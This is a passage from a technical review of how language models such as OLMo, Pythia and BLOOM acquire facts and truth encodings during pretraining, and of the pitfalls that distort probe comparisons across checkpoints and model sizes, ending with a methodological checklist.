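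Some relations did not fit this pattern. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the causality score was only 44% and the average pair had co-occurred only about 21 times. A model can evidently recall rare facts without a single linear map for them. Conversely, the map from foods to their countries of origin reached a causality score of 65% when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Such gaps mostly closed by the end of training.

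The thresholds are averages over relations, which differ in more than frequency. For example, many musicians play the guitar, but a capital usually belongs to only one country. Larger models seem to need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues point out that three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-J was also trained on different text. The cleanest test would be to retrain the model with the same facts appearing more or less often.

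A model's recall of a fact in one language may also depend on how often the fact appears in other languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), OLMo-7B's recall improved early and depended mainly on how frequent a fact was, regardless of language. But the model also recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mostly through transfer from English, and especially when the relation involved names.

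### The plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented facts so they could control their frequency. They trained a decoder with 8 layers and 44 million parameters on biographies of made-up people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. Every biography used a new mixture of sentence templates, and they tested the model on templates not used for that person in training. They measured its loss on the attribute words, again without a probe, and compared it with the loss of a model that predicts attributes only from how common they are overall.

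Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned the general distribution of attributes and reached the baseline. It then stayed there, sometimes for a long time, before starting to learn who had which attribute. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by the route that a recalled fact takes through the network:

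1. An early attention layer collects the parts of a name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers use the result as a key and add what they store about that person.
3. A late attention layer looks back from the place where the attribute is due, and copies the relevant fact.

Training corrects the stored facts by sending the error back along the route used to recall them. Until the late attention layer attends to the name, the error from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words, and the feed-forward layers receive little useful correction. Recall therefore improves slowly, even though every batch contains the facts.

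To test this, they saved a model's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at several points in training, then trained new models from scratch with those patterns imposed. The new models learned faster the later in the plateau the patterns came from, and had no plateau when the patterns came from after it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attended to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps it guess a typical birthplace but draws attention away from the name.

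The experiment shows that attention was the bottleneck on this task. The researchers say it is speculation that each kind of fact in ordinary text has its own plateau.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data far more often than others, because the model could build the recall route on them and reuse it for everyone else. After the plateau, an even distribution worked better because the people who appeared rarely lowered the overall score. Training on a small group first and then on everyone combined the two advantages.

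These results seem to conflict with those of Merullo and colleagues, who found that only the count mattered. Zucchet and colleagues infer that the finished model does not retain facts that appeared in training before the plateau ended, which would make timing important. The two can be reconciled if timing matters only very early in training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia-6.9B could already complete 24% of a set of factual statements after about 6 billion tokens. The first OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues studied is at 41 billion tokens. The recall route had probably formed by then, so their study could not have detected an early effect of timing.

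### One fact, several questions

So far, this section has counted a fact as learned based on one kind of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model that learns a fact becomes able to use it in every format at the same time. They used the model's output probabilities and trained no probe, so their results show when in training the model can answer, which may be later than when the fact becomes decodable.

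The study used 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B: 100 from the main pretraining stage, the last from each of the two later pretraining stages, and three post-trained models. The test set held 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations (capitals, official languages, locations of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments). Each fact appeared in six formats, with ten wordings per format. A fact counted as retrieved in a format when the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it retrieved a quarter of the facts in that format.

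If all formats drew on one store, a fact should be available in a format as soon as two conditions held: the model could retrieve it in some other format, and it was competent in this one. With E for the first checkpoint at which something happens, the prediction is

E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

Suppose a model becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000 and first produces "Paris" in a fill-in-the-blank question at step 100,000. It should then also pick "Paris" in multiple choice by step 100,000. The co-emergence rate is the share of facts that meet this expectation.

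| Format | Model competent from | Co-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in a blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Pick the wrong answer | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judge a statement true or false | end of the last pretraining stage | 65.3% |

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that Elhelo and colleagues could test, and for 50.3% in the 32B model. The direction of transfer also mattered. Once the model could produce a fact by continuing a sentence, it could use it in the other formats 62 to 94% of the time. Facts it could only pick from a list carried over to the other formats, apart from true-or-false judgements, 3 to 42% of the time. They suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. This probably also explains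 why sentence continuation has the lowest rate in the table. Each format's rate excludes facts the model learned first in that format, and many of the facts counted for sentence continuation would have appeared first as multiple-choice answers.

The 47.9% figure may overstate how separate the formats are. A model counts as competent in a format once it retrieves a quarter of the facts, so up to three quarters can still be missing at that point. The checkpoints are also about 14,000 steps apart, and a fact that becomes retrievable one checkpoint late counts as a failure, the same as one that never does. Changing the probability threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 left the failure rate near 50% in the 7B model, but this doesn't address the competence cutoff or the checkpoint spacing.

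A second analysis avoids them by not using onsets. Elhelo and colleagues modelled the log-probability of each correct answer as the sum of how well the model knows the fact and how good it is at the format. If the model had a single store of facts, these two terms should be enough. But the particular combination of fact and format explained a further 4% of the variance early in pretraining, 10% at the end of the main stage and 23% in the final post-trained model.

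They also searched finished OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that matter for one fact in one format. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89%, but by no more than 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts. The search favoured sets with this selectivity, so the result shows that separable parts exist, but not how much the formats share.

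### A direction for truth

OLMo 3 learned to judge statements true or false much later than it learned to state the facts. Probes on several fully trained models, however, can separate true from false statements along a single direction in the activations. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training might create such a direction, in which "true" means the answer that the training text usually gives.

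They start from the observation that false statements cluster. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, about 2% of the events were definitely false, and two false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore give a higher probability to another, and so predict the next words better. To isolate this effect, they trained small transformers on four-token sequences of subject, attribute, subject, attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random.

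The simplest of these models has one layer, which averages information from the tokens read so far. It comes to encode truth in these steps:

1. The model memorises the correct attribute for each subject.
2. Each subject then adds its correct attribute to the running total and subtracts itself. Each attribute does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself.
3. If the attribute is correct, these contributions cancel in pairs. If it is wrong, four unrelated pieces remain and the activation vector is longer.
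4. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed length, divides by that length. Everything else in the vector ends up larger after a true statement than after a false one, and a linear probe can read the difference.

In symbols, the contributions after a subject x and an attribute y add up to

−α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(x′) + β₁ u(y′) − β₂ u(y)

where x′ is the subject that y really belongs to, y′ is the correct attribute for x, e and u mark separate sets of coordinates, and the coefficients are positive. For a true statement x′ = x and y′ = y. Suppose all four coefficients equal 1, the rest of the vector has a squared length of 2, and the averaging halves the contributions. A true statement then leaves a squared length of 2 and a false one a squared length of 3. A fixed component of size 1 becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in the first case and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in the second. Ravfogel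 and colleagues proved that without the normalisation no linear probe could separate the two cases at this position.

The rescaling also helps the model by making its prediction for the second attribute more confident after a true statement and less confident after a false one.

A one-layer model with all its weights trained at ρ = 0.99 memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches. Truth became linearly decodable only at about batch 7,500, and quite suddenly. Higher values of ρ delayed this, and at ρ = 1 it never happened. This fits the training incentive, since knowing whether a sequence is truthful reduces prediction error by at most 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and by only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Small transformers trained on real factual statements, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two phases.

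The results for Pythia-6.9B are less clear-cut. At each checkpoint, Ravfogel and colleagues gave the model a series of factual statements and trained a linear probe to tell whether the earlier statements were true or false. They also recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Correct completions | Truth probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
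| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 126 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 88% | 0.83 |

They read these numbers as resembling the two phases, with memorisation first and then a slower rise in truth encoding. But the two columns rise almost together. At step 20,000 the model had reached 75% of its final recall, and the probe had made 77% of its final gain over chance. The AUROC of 0.38 at step 0 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the scores are noisy and small differences mean little.

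Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign in Pythia-6.9B of the toy model's proposed mechanism, in which normalisation creates the truth direction. The signal instead builds up gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one possible way for a truth direction to arise. One of its predictions did hold in Llama 3 8B, where the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when a statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones.

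### Comparison with encoders

Decoders, like encoders, broadly learn grammar before facts. In Pythia-6.9B, subject number was decodable by step 512, when the model could not yet complete any of the factual statements. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar order over the first trillion training tokens of models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families. They gave the models 91 small tasks and recorded when each model passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying and simple coreference came first, then changes of letter case, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The rank correlation between any two models' task orders was 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

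That agreement depended on the fixed threshold, and the correlations fell substantially with a relative threshold. The RoBERTa percentages also use a relative threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with these decoder onsets, even where the order is the same.

Frequency also affects decoder models, and work on them has measured the effect. Thresholds like those for co-occurrence could also help explain why MultiBERTs took longer to level off on companies than on numbers.

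It is harder to tell whether syntax or meaning becomes decodable first in decoder models, because the evidence on meaning comes from vector similarity, output tests and a few analyses of internal features. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for example, the features most important to Pythia-1B's grammar shifted during training from suffixes and irregular plurals to named entities and more abstract noun patterns. None of this evidence replaces a study that uses the same kind of probe for every task, as the MultiBERTs study did.

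Absolute timing does not transfer simply from one model to another. Subject number was decodable in Pythia-6.9B by step 512, while the steep phase in MultiBERTs lasted until about step 10,000. Measured in tokens, the order may be reversed, with a billion for Pythia-6.9B and 133 million for MultiBERTs.

Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested whether some skills depend on others, which the encoder studies could not establish. They built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both, all 3 of which involved picking out a word's first letter. A model can therefore pass a combined task before it passes a test of a component on its own.

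## What distorts comparisons between checkpoints and model sizes

A probe's score can change between checkpoints or model sizes for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. The labels may be predictable from the words alone, the scale of the activations may change, and a probe on a wider model has more parameters and can memorise more of its training data. Some published checkpoints are copies of others under the wrong step number. Any of these can reverse the order in which two properties seem to emerge, or create an apparent rise or fall that never happened during training.

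### Lexical floors and saturation

Reblitz-Richardson trained four kinds of probe on 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to 36,000. Each kind learns to distinguish the two sentences in a pair. The standard moral pairs differ by one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The sentiment pairs swap an adjective, such as "excellent" for "terrible", and the syntax pairs match a correct sentence with a scrambled or ungrammatical one. The compositional moral pairs keep the action the same and change a milder word, so a lie told to "protect" a brother is paired with a lie told to "humiliate" him.

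Reblitz-Richardson also used a word classifier to measure each set's lexical floor.

| Probe | Lexical floor | Onset (accuracy of 0.70) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | step 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | step 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | 0.63 | step 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | step 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

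Properties with higher lexical floors have earlier onsets, so the table could show the order in which the model learns the four properties, or just how easy the four datasets are. The threshold of 0.70 adds to the problem because it is below two of the floors. At onset, the standard moral probe was ten points less accurate than the word classifier, and the sentiment probe was slightly less accurate. It would be more informative to define onset as the first checkpoint where a probe beats its lexical floor. The standard moral probe had done so by step 4,000, with an accuracy of 0.94.

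The gap in onset between the last two probes is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson ran the compositional probe on four random splits of the data, and its onset came at step 4,000 in two of them and at step 7,000 in the other two. The syntax probe, whose onset came at step 6,000, was run on only one split.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies on a different test to show that the model represents more than single words. The compositional set has four types of construction, where the moral difference depends on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles involved. The probe trains on three types and is tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their telling words. On the fully trained model, its average accuracy was 0.848, close to the 0.858 it reached when trained on all four. A word classifier fell to 0.598 on the same test. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's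 score started at 0.55, passed the word classifier's by step 2,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000.

This rules out memorised words as the explanation, but not fully their connotations. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant, so a probe that detects pleasantness could transfer between constructions without combining the word with its context. The word classifier can't do this, because it treats all words as unrelated. Some pairs count against this explanation, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, where the less pleasant word belongs to the kinder act. A classifier on GloVe vectors, one of the baselines that Liu and colleagues used for RoBERTa, would show how much of the 0.848 comes from connotation.

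#### Harmful prompts and a random model

Strong lexical cues can make a randomly initialised model look knowledgeable. In an exploratory LessWrong report, Maruyama and Pace probed for harmfulness at 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which covers topics such as violence and financial crime, and harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. Their probe was the direction from the average activation of the harmless prompts to that of the harmful ones. Its AUROC was already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including near step 0, and stayed high throughout training.

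They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. Early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose gradually with training. Another test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same prompts. The untrained model scored 0.5 to 0.7, and scores rose more steadily with training. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, high early scores returned, probably because the two classes now differed in sentence structure. Rewording can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another, so each new version of a test set needs its own step-0 baseline.

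#### Scores that reach the ceiling

The standard moral probe's average accuracy was 0.94 at step 4,000 and 0.95 at step 36,000, so any change in how the model represented moral words between those steps barely affected the score. Scores near the maximum can also hide differences between model sizes. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four small families of tasks. The AUROC was at least 0.99 for every size from step 1,000, the first checkpoint in the study, so it doesn't distinguish between the sizes or the checkpoints.

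Researchers can use a harder dataset, or a measure that can still vary, such as probe error or codelength. Reblitz-Richardson proposes another measure, fragility, which introduces its own distortion.

### Activation scale

Fragility is how little random noise it takes to make a trained probe fail. Reblitz-Richardson measures it by the critical noise of each layer:

σ\*(ℓ) = min { σ in S : A(f, h + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

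Here f is the probe trained on layer ℓ, h is the held-out activations, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ added to every number in h. A is the probe's accuracy on the noisy activations. The list of noise levels, S, consists of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, plus 30 and 100 in some runs. The critical noise is the smallest level that pushes accuracy below 0.6, so a low value means the representation is fragile. If no level does this, the critical noise is the highest level on the list.

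This measure depends on how large the activations are. A probe's decision changes when noise carries an activation vector across the boundary between yes and no. The distance to that boundary is |w · h + b| / ‖w‖, and the chance that noise flips the decision is

Φ( − |w · h + b| / (σ‖w‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every activation doubles and the probe is refitted, the distances double too. The probe then tolerates twice as much noise, although its accuracy is the same and the model represents nothing new.

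In OLMo 2 1B, the root mean square (RMS) size of activations grew about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. This made the late layers look far more robust, with critical noise almost 15 times that of the early layers at step 10,000 and 7 times at step 36,000. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to an RMS of 1 at every checkpoint and refitted the probes, the ratio fell to about 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints robustness no longer increased consistently with depth. The remaining factor of 2 might not be real either, because rescaling equalises the size of the activations but not how they spread over different directions.

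Rescaling also removed most of the change over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the raw critical noise, averaged over layers, fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled value rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. The raw values alone would suggest that the representation was becoming more brittle after accuracy had levelled off.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends the rescaled measure for comparing layers and the raw one for comparisons within a layer, including between checkpoints. But if rescaling flattens the curve over training, the size of the activations must have changed, so raw comparisons between checkpoints seem unsafe. Maruyama and Pace saw similar changes in OLMo 3 7B, where the spread of activations around their class averages shrank by several orders of magnitude during pretraining. In Xun's study, the part of the activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of 2 to 57 from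 step 1,000 to the end of training, depending on model size. Without dividing by the overall size of the activations, it's hard to tell how much of that growth is specific to the probed property.

#### Fine-tuning on three kinds of text

Scale also affects comparisons between models trained on different text. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step 1,000 checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on three corpora using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One corpus contained fables and fairy tales, another contained repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third contained writing by Darwin, as a control. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the standard moral probe's best accuracy was about the same for all three (0.74 to 0.75), but the critical noise was lower for the repeated statements (5.63) than for the tales (7.38) or Darwin (6.94).

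The model trained on repeated statements also had activations about 10% smaller than the other two, which alone would lower its critical noise. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the values with an exact formula instead of a list of noise levels, and corrected for scale. The order stayed the same, with 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the others, but the correction removed about two thirds of the difference. The 95% interval for the gap between tales and statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91. Fragility may reflect an effect of the training text that accuracy does not, but the evidence is weak.

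The scale of activations can affect ordinary probes too. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, and if a model's activations are half as large, the probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions. Standardising the activations first, using means and standard deviations from the training examples, avoids this.

### Probe capacity and width

Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give a linear probe more weights to adjust. Pythia-410M's vectors have 1,024 numbers and Pythia-1B's have 2,048. With the same labelled examples, a probe on the larger model can memorise much more.

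Thomas Cover worked out how much in the 1960s. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one yes or no at random. A linear probe with a bias term can separate some of these labellings perfectly and not others. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives Cover's formula for a boundary that must pass through the origin, and *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) explains that a bias term amounts to adding one dimension. The share of labellings that the probe can fit is then

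P(N, d) = 2^−(N−1) · Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k = 0 to d

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. With four points in a plane, P is (1 + 3 + 3) / 8, or 7/8. A straight line can therefore produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it can't produce are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

P(N, d) is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin, which makes it easy to estimate for large N. For 2,500 labelled points, the expected number of heads in 2,499 tosses is about 1,250, with a standard deviation of 25.

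- In 2,048 dimensions, the limit of 2,048 heads is 32 standard deviations above the expected number. The probe can fit almost any random labelling.
- In 1,024 dimensions, the limit is 9 standard deviations below it. The chance of fitting a random labelling is about 1 in 10^19.

The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains that P approaches a step function when the dimension is large, with the step at about twice as many points as dimensions. With 2,500 labels, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B fall on opposite sides of this step, so a perfect score on the training examples would be informative for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

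Cover's formula assumes points in general position, meaning that no unusually large group of them lies on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Activations can violate this assumption. In the first layer of a decoder, for example, the same token may have nearly the same vector each time it appears, and no probe can give two identical vectors different labels. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that a probe can fit fewer labellings when the assumption fails. Model width therefore gives an upper limit on capacity, and the real capacity can change between checkpoints of the same model as the activations spread out or contract.

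Many studies train on so few examples, relative to the size of their vectors, that a probe can fit almost any labels perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson's compositional probe, for example, is trained on 320 sentences with vectors of 2,048 numbers, so its accuracy is meaningful only because it is tested on other sentences.

#### Held-out data, control labels and regularisation

Testing probes on held-out data is the basic remedy for memorisation, since a probe that has only memorised random labels scores 50% on new examples. The split has to keep related examples together. Wang and colleagues did this for forms of the same word when probing BLOOM, and Reblitz-Richardson kept both halves of each sentence pair on the same side for the transfer and word-classifier tests. Even held-out accuracy doesn't make probes of different widths fully comparable. If some training labels are wrong, a wide probe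 can fit the mistakes and lose accuracy on new examples, while a narrow one can't fit most of them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested 20 base models and found that probe error also depends on the number of labels and the size of the model.

Control labels directly measure how much a probe memorises words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) assign each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can only score well on them by recognising the word. For each model size, subtracting the control score from the score on the real labels shows how much of the accuracy goes beyond memorised words.

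One set of random labels isn't enough for a control, because at a late checkpoint the resulting direction could separate harmful from harmless prompts by chance. Maruyama and Pace shuffled the labels of their harmful and harmless training prompts 20 times and tested each resulting direction against the true labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the expected 0.5, but at late checkpoints individual runs could land far above or below that. They think this happened because late checkpoints separate the two groups so cleanly. If a shuffle puts slightly more harmful prompts in one class, the class averages differ a little along the real harmfulness direction. With little other variation, that small difference is enough to sort the test prompts almost perfectly, in the right order or in reverse.

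Regularisation limits a probe's capacity by penalising large weights. A fixed penalty affects models differently because they differ in width and activation size. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) chose the penalty by cross-validation, which splits the training examples into parts and tests each setting on the part left out, so the final test examples play no role in the choice.

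Besides affecting how a probe trains, width can make information easier to recover linearly, even from an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated pairs of numbers, transformed them with a fixed random function and fed the result to a small network with random weights. They then trained a linear probe to recover the original pairs from the network's output. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe recovered them almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. A wide random network produces so many different combinations of its input that some weighted sum of them is close to each original number. The step-0 baseline can therefore rise with model size, so each size needs its own baseline.

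Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations. At a width of 1,024, the original numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's output, and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This test suits models whose activations mostly describe a few known quantities. A language model's activations encode much more than, say, the number of a noun, so a low reverse score would be weak evidence that the model hadn't learned the property.

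### The choice of layer

A model with 16 layers gives 16 probe scores at each checkpoint. If researchers use the test examples to choose the best layer, the score they report for it is too high, because choosing the highest score favors layers that did well partly by chance.

Picking the best layer by its test accuracy inflates the reported score. On 80 test sentences, a probe with no real information scores 0.50 on average, with a standard error of 0.056. If layers were independent, the best such probe across Pythia-1B's 16 layers would score about 0.60 by luck, and the best across Pythia-12B's 36 layers about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. It also shrinks as accuracy approaches 1, because the standard error does. Early checkpoints therefore gain more than late ones, which makes onsets appear too early.

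Ravulapalli and Chadha study prompts that pair several entities with tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one entity's task. Their probe tries to read the right task from the activations. They found that an older version of their Pythia results had chosen the best layer by test accuracy, so they dropped the plot of those results and based nothing on it. The code that trained the probes for their OLMo 2 results is missing, and they say that nobody can now check how it chose the layers.

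There are several sound ways to handle layers, and they answer slightly different questions:

- Choosing the best layer at each checkpoint on a separate validation set shows whether the property is readable anywhere in the model. The chosen layer can jump around. In an analysis of OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the best layer changed with the probe's random seed.
- Fixing one layer in advance makes checkpoints directly comparable, but can miss information that sits elsewhere early on. Maruyama and Pace picked layer 15 because it worked best in the final Instruct model. Wang and colleagues picked layers 13 and 17 on the fully trained BLOOM-560M and used them for every checkpoint and size. Both choices favour late checkpoints if information moves between layers, as it did in MultiBERTs.
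- Averaging over all layers, as Reblitz-Richardson does for onsets, requires no choice, but it dilutes a property that only a few layers carry. The compositional moral information in OLMo 2 1B was most readable in layers 8 to 10.

Choices in the probing setup, such as which layer to probe, can matter more than the differences under study. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes used a fixed middle layer and scored 0.65 to 0.71 at the end of training for the Pythia models of 1B parameters and above. In an independently written version of the experiment, which used one layer chosen on separate data, the probe on Pythia-1.4B reached 0.97. The two versions differ in more than the layer, but comparing the 1.4B score from the second with the 6.9B score from the first would make the smaller model look far better.

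### Duplicate and faulty checkpoints

Checkpoint files can contain the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues found duplicate pairs in BLOOM, including steps 10,000 and 500,000 of the 560M model and steps 250,000 and 300,000 of the 1.7B model. If both 560M files hold the early weights, a probe curve would appear to collapse at step 500,000. If both hold the late weights, the curve would appear to reach its late-training level by step 10,000. Two identical files from late in training distort the curve less visibly, because they look like a plateau.

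Pythia-2.8B has the same kind of fault. Xun compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, and found files in the standard release with different labels but identical weights. A user had separately reported that the model's early checkpoints were all the same. Checking that a file loads and has the right size would not reveal the duplicates. Xun switched to a release that passed the hash check, while Ravulapalli and Chadha left the 2.8B model out.

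EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile, a large public text collection, and a second set on a version with duplicate documents removed. According to retraining experiments in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, the 2.8B model labelled "deduped" was most likely trained on the standard Pile. If so, in a comparison across the deduplicated set, the 2.8B model differs from the others in training data as well as size.

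A hash check finds duplicate files, but not a file that contains the wrong weights. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 seems to come from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other but far from those at step 116,000. The paper excludes every measurement that used the bad file. In a probe curve, such a file would appear as a sudden spike or dip lasting one checkpoint. Measuring the distance between the weights of neighbouring checkpoints is a simple way to find these cases.

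Model names can also be misleading. EleutherAI retrained the Pythia suite to fix inconsistent training settings and renamed the models in January 2023, and the old versions are still available. The *Pythia-6.9B* model card reports no difference in benchmark results between the two versions, but matching benchmark results at the end of training don't guarantee matching probe curves during training. A study should therefore give the exact release it used, not just the model's name.

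### Steps, schedules and gaps between checkpoints

Converting steps to tokens removes the most obvious mismatch between runs. A step of OLMo 2 1B covers about 2.1 million tokens, the same as a Pythia step, but a step of OLMo 3 7B covers at least twice as many. If an onset occurs at step 1,000 in both OLMo models, the 7B model has therefore seen at least twice as much text by then. Token counts can still include repeated text. The deduplicated Pythia models, for example, go through their corpus about one and a half times.

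Models that have trained on the same number of tokens can be at different stages of their runs. After 36,000 steps, both Pythia and OLMo 2 1B have processed about 76 billion tokens, but Pythia is a quarter of the way through its run and OLMo 2 1B less than 4%. The stage matters because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls. Pythia's warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, so the learning rate is still rising at all its checkpoints up to step 1,000. Wang, Tang and Qi began their measurements at step 7,000 partly to exclude the warm-up. If a probe score levels off late in a Pythia run, the falling learning rate may be part of the reason, and the same model might have kept improving on a longer schedule.

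Gaps between checkpoints can also hide when an ability first appears. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe had its measured onset at step 1,000, but the previous checkpoint was step 0, so the true onset could be anywhere in between. Ravulapalli and Chadha wanted to know whether the right task became decodable before the model could name it, but in Pythia-1.4B the probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint. They could compare how fast and how high the probe's and the model's scores rose, but not which started rising first.

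Short-lived changes can go unnoticed when checkpoints are far apart. Early in training, Pythia-160M does worse than chance for a while on indirect object identification, which tests whether a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too sparse to show the dip properly, so teys7007 retrained the model for *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* and saved checkpoints densely through this phase. Indirect object identification is a behavioural test, but a probe score could also dip between two checkpoints.

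Uneven gaps between checkpoints can make gradual changes look sudden. Maruyama and Pace's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first, then 10,000, then 100,000. Some of the jumps in their curves fall where the spacing widens or a new training stage begins, and they warn that the spacing may exaggerate these jumps. Plotting results against tokens on a logarithmic axis, instead of spacing the checkpoints evenly, makes the gaps visible.

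### A checklist for a sound comparison

1. Hash every checkpoint file, measure the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, and record the exact release.
2. Convert steps to tokens. Mark the end of the warm-up, any changes of training stage and the share of the full run that the checkpoints cover.
3. Measure the step-0 baseline for every model size and the lexical floor for every dataset. Count an onset only once the probe beats both.
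4. Keep related examples on the same side of the split, and include a test with wording or constructions that the probe did not train on.
5. Standardise the activations at each layer and checkpoint before adding noise or penalising weights.
6. Use the same labelled examples for all models, ideally many more than twice the width of the widest one. If that isn't possible, report control scores for each size, averaged over several sets of random labels.
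7. Fix the layer in advance or choose it on validation data, and show the scores for all layers alongside.
8. Choose the probe's penalty on training or validation data, separately for each model and checkpoint.
9. Repeat each probe over several data splits and, where runs exist, several pretraining seeds, since models that differ only in their seed can score differently.
10. Report an onset as the interval between two checkpoints, with the threshold used. If scores are near the ceiling, switch to probe error, codelength or a harder dataset.

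## Properties that become decodable and then fade

Most probe scores rise during pretraining and then level off. Across the 50 runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, the linguistic information probes could decode was close to its final level by step 10,000. But some scores fall. ALBERT's score for semantic roles peaked near step 150,000 and then dipped, and cross-lingual alignment can drop partway through multilingual pretraining. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the information.

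### Four causes of a falling score

- Loss: the activations no longer carry the information in any form that a probe of reasonable size could read.
- Relocation: the information moves to another layer, or into a form that a linear probe can't read. In MultiBERTs, topic information moved to lower layers and sentiment to higher ones, so a probe fixed on one layer could show a fall in either.
- Crowding: the signal is as large as before, but other features have grown along the same directions and blur it.
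- Measurement: the probe, the checkpoint file or the scale of the activations has changed, and the information has not. Most of the fall in raw critical noise in OLMo 2 1B was a scale effect of this kind.

#### A worked example of crowding

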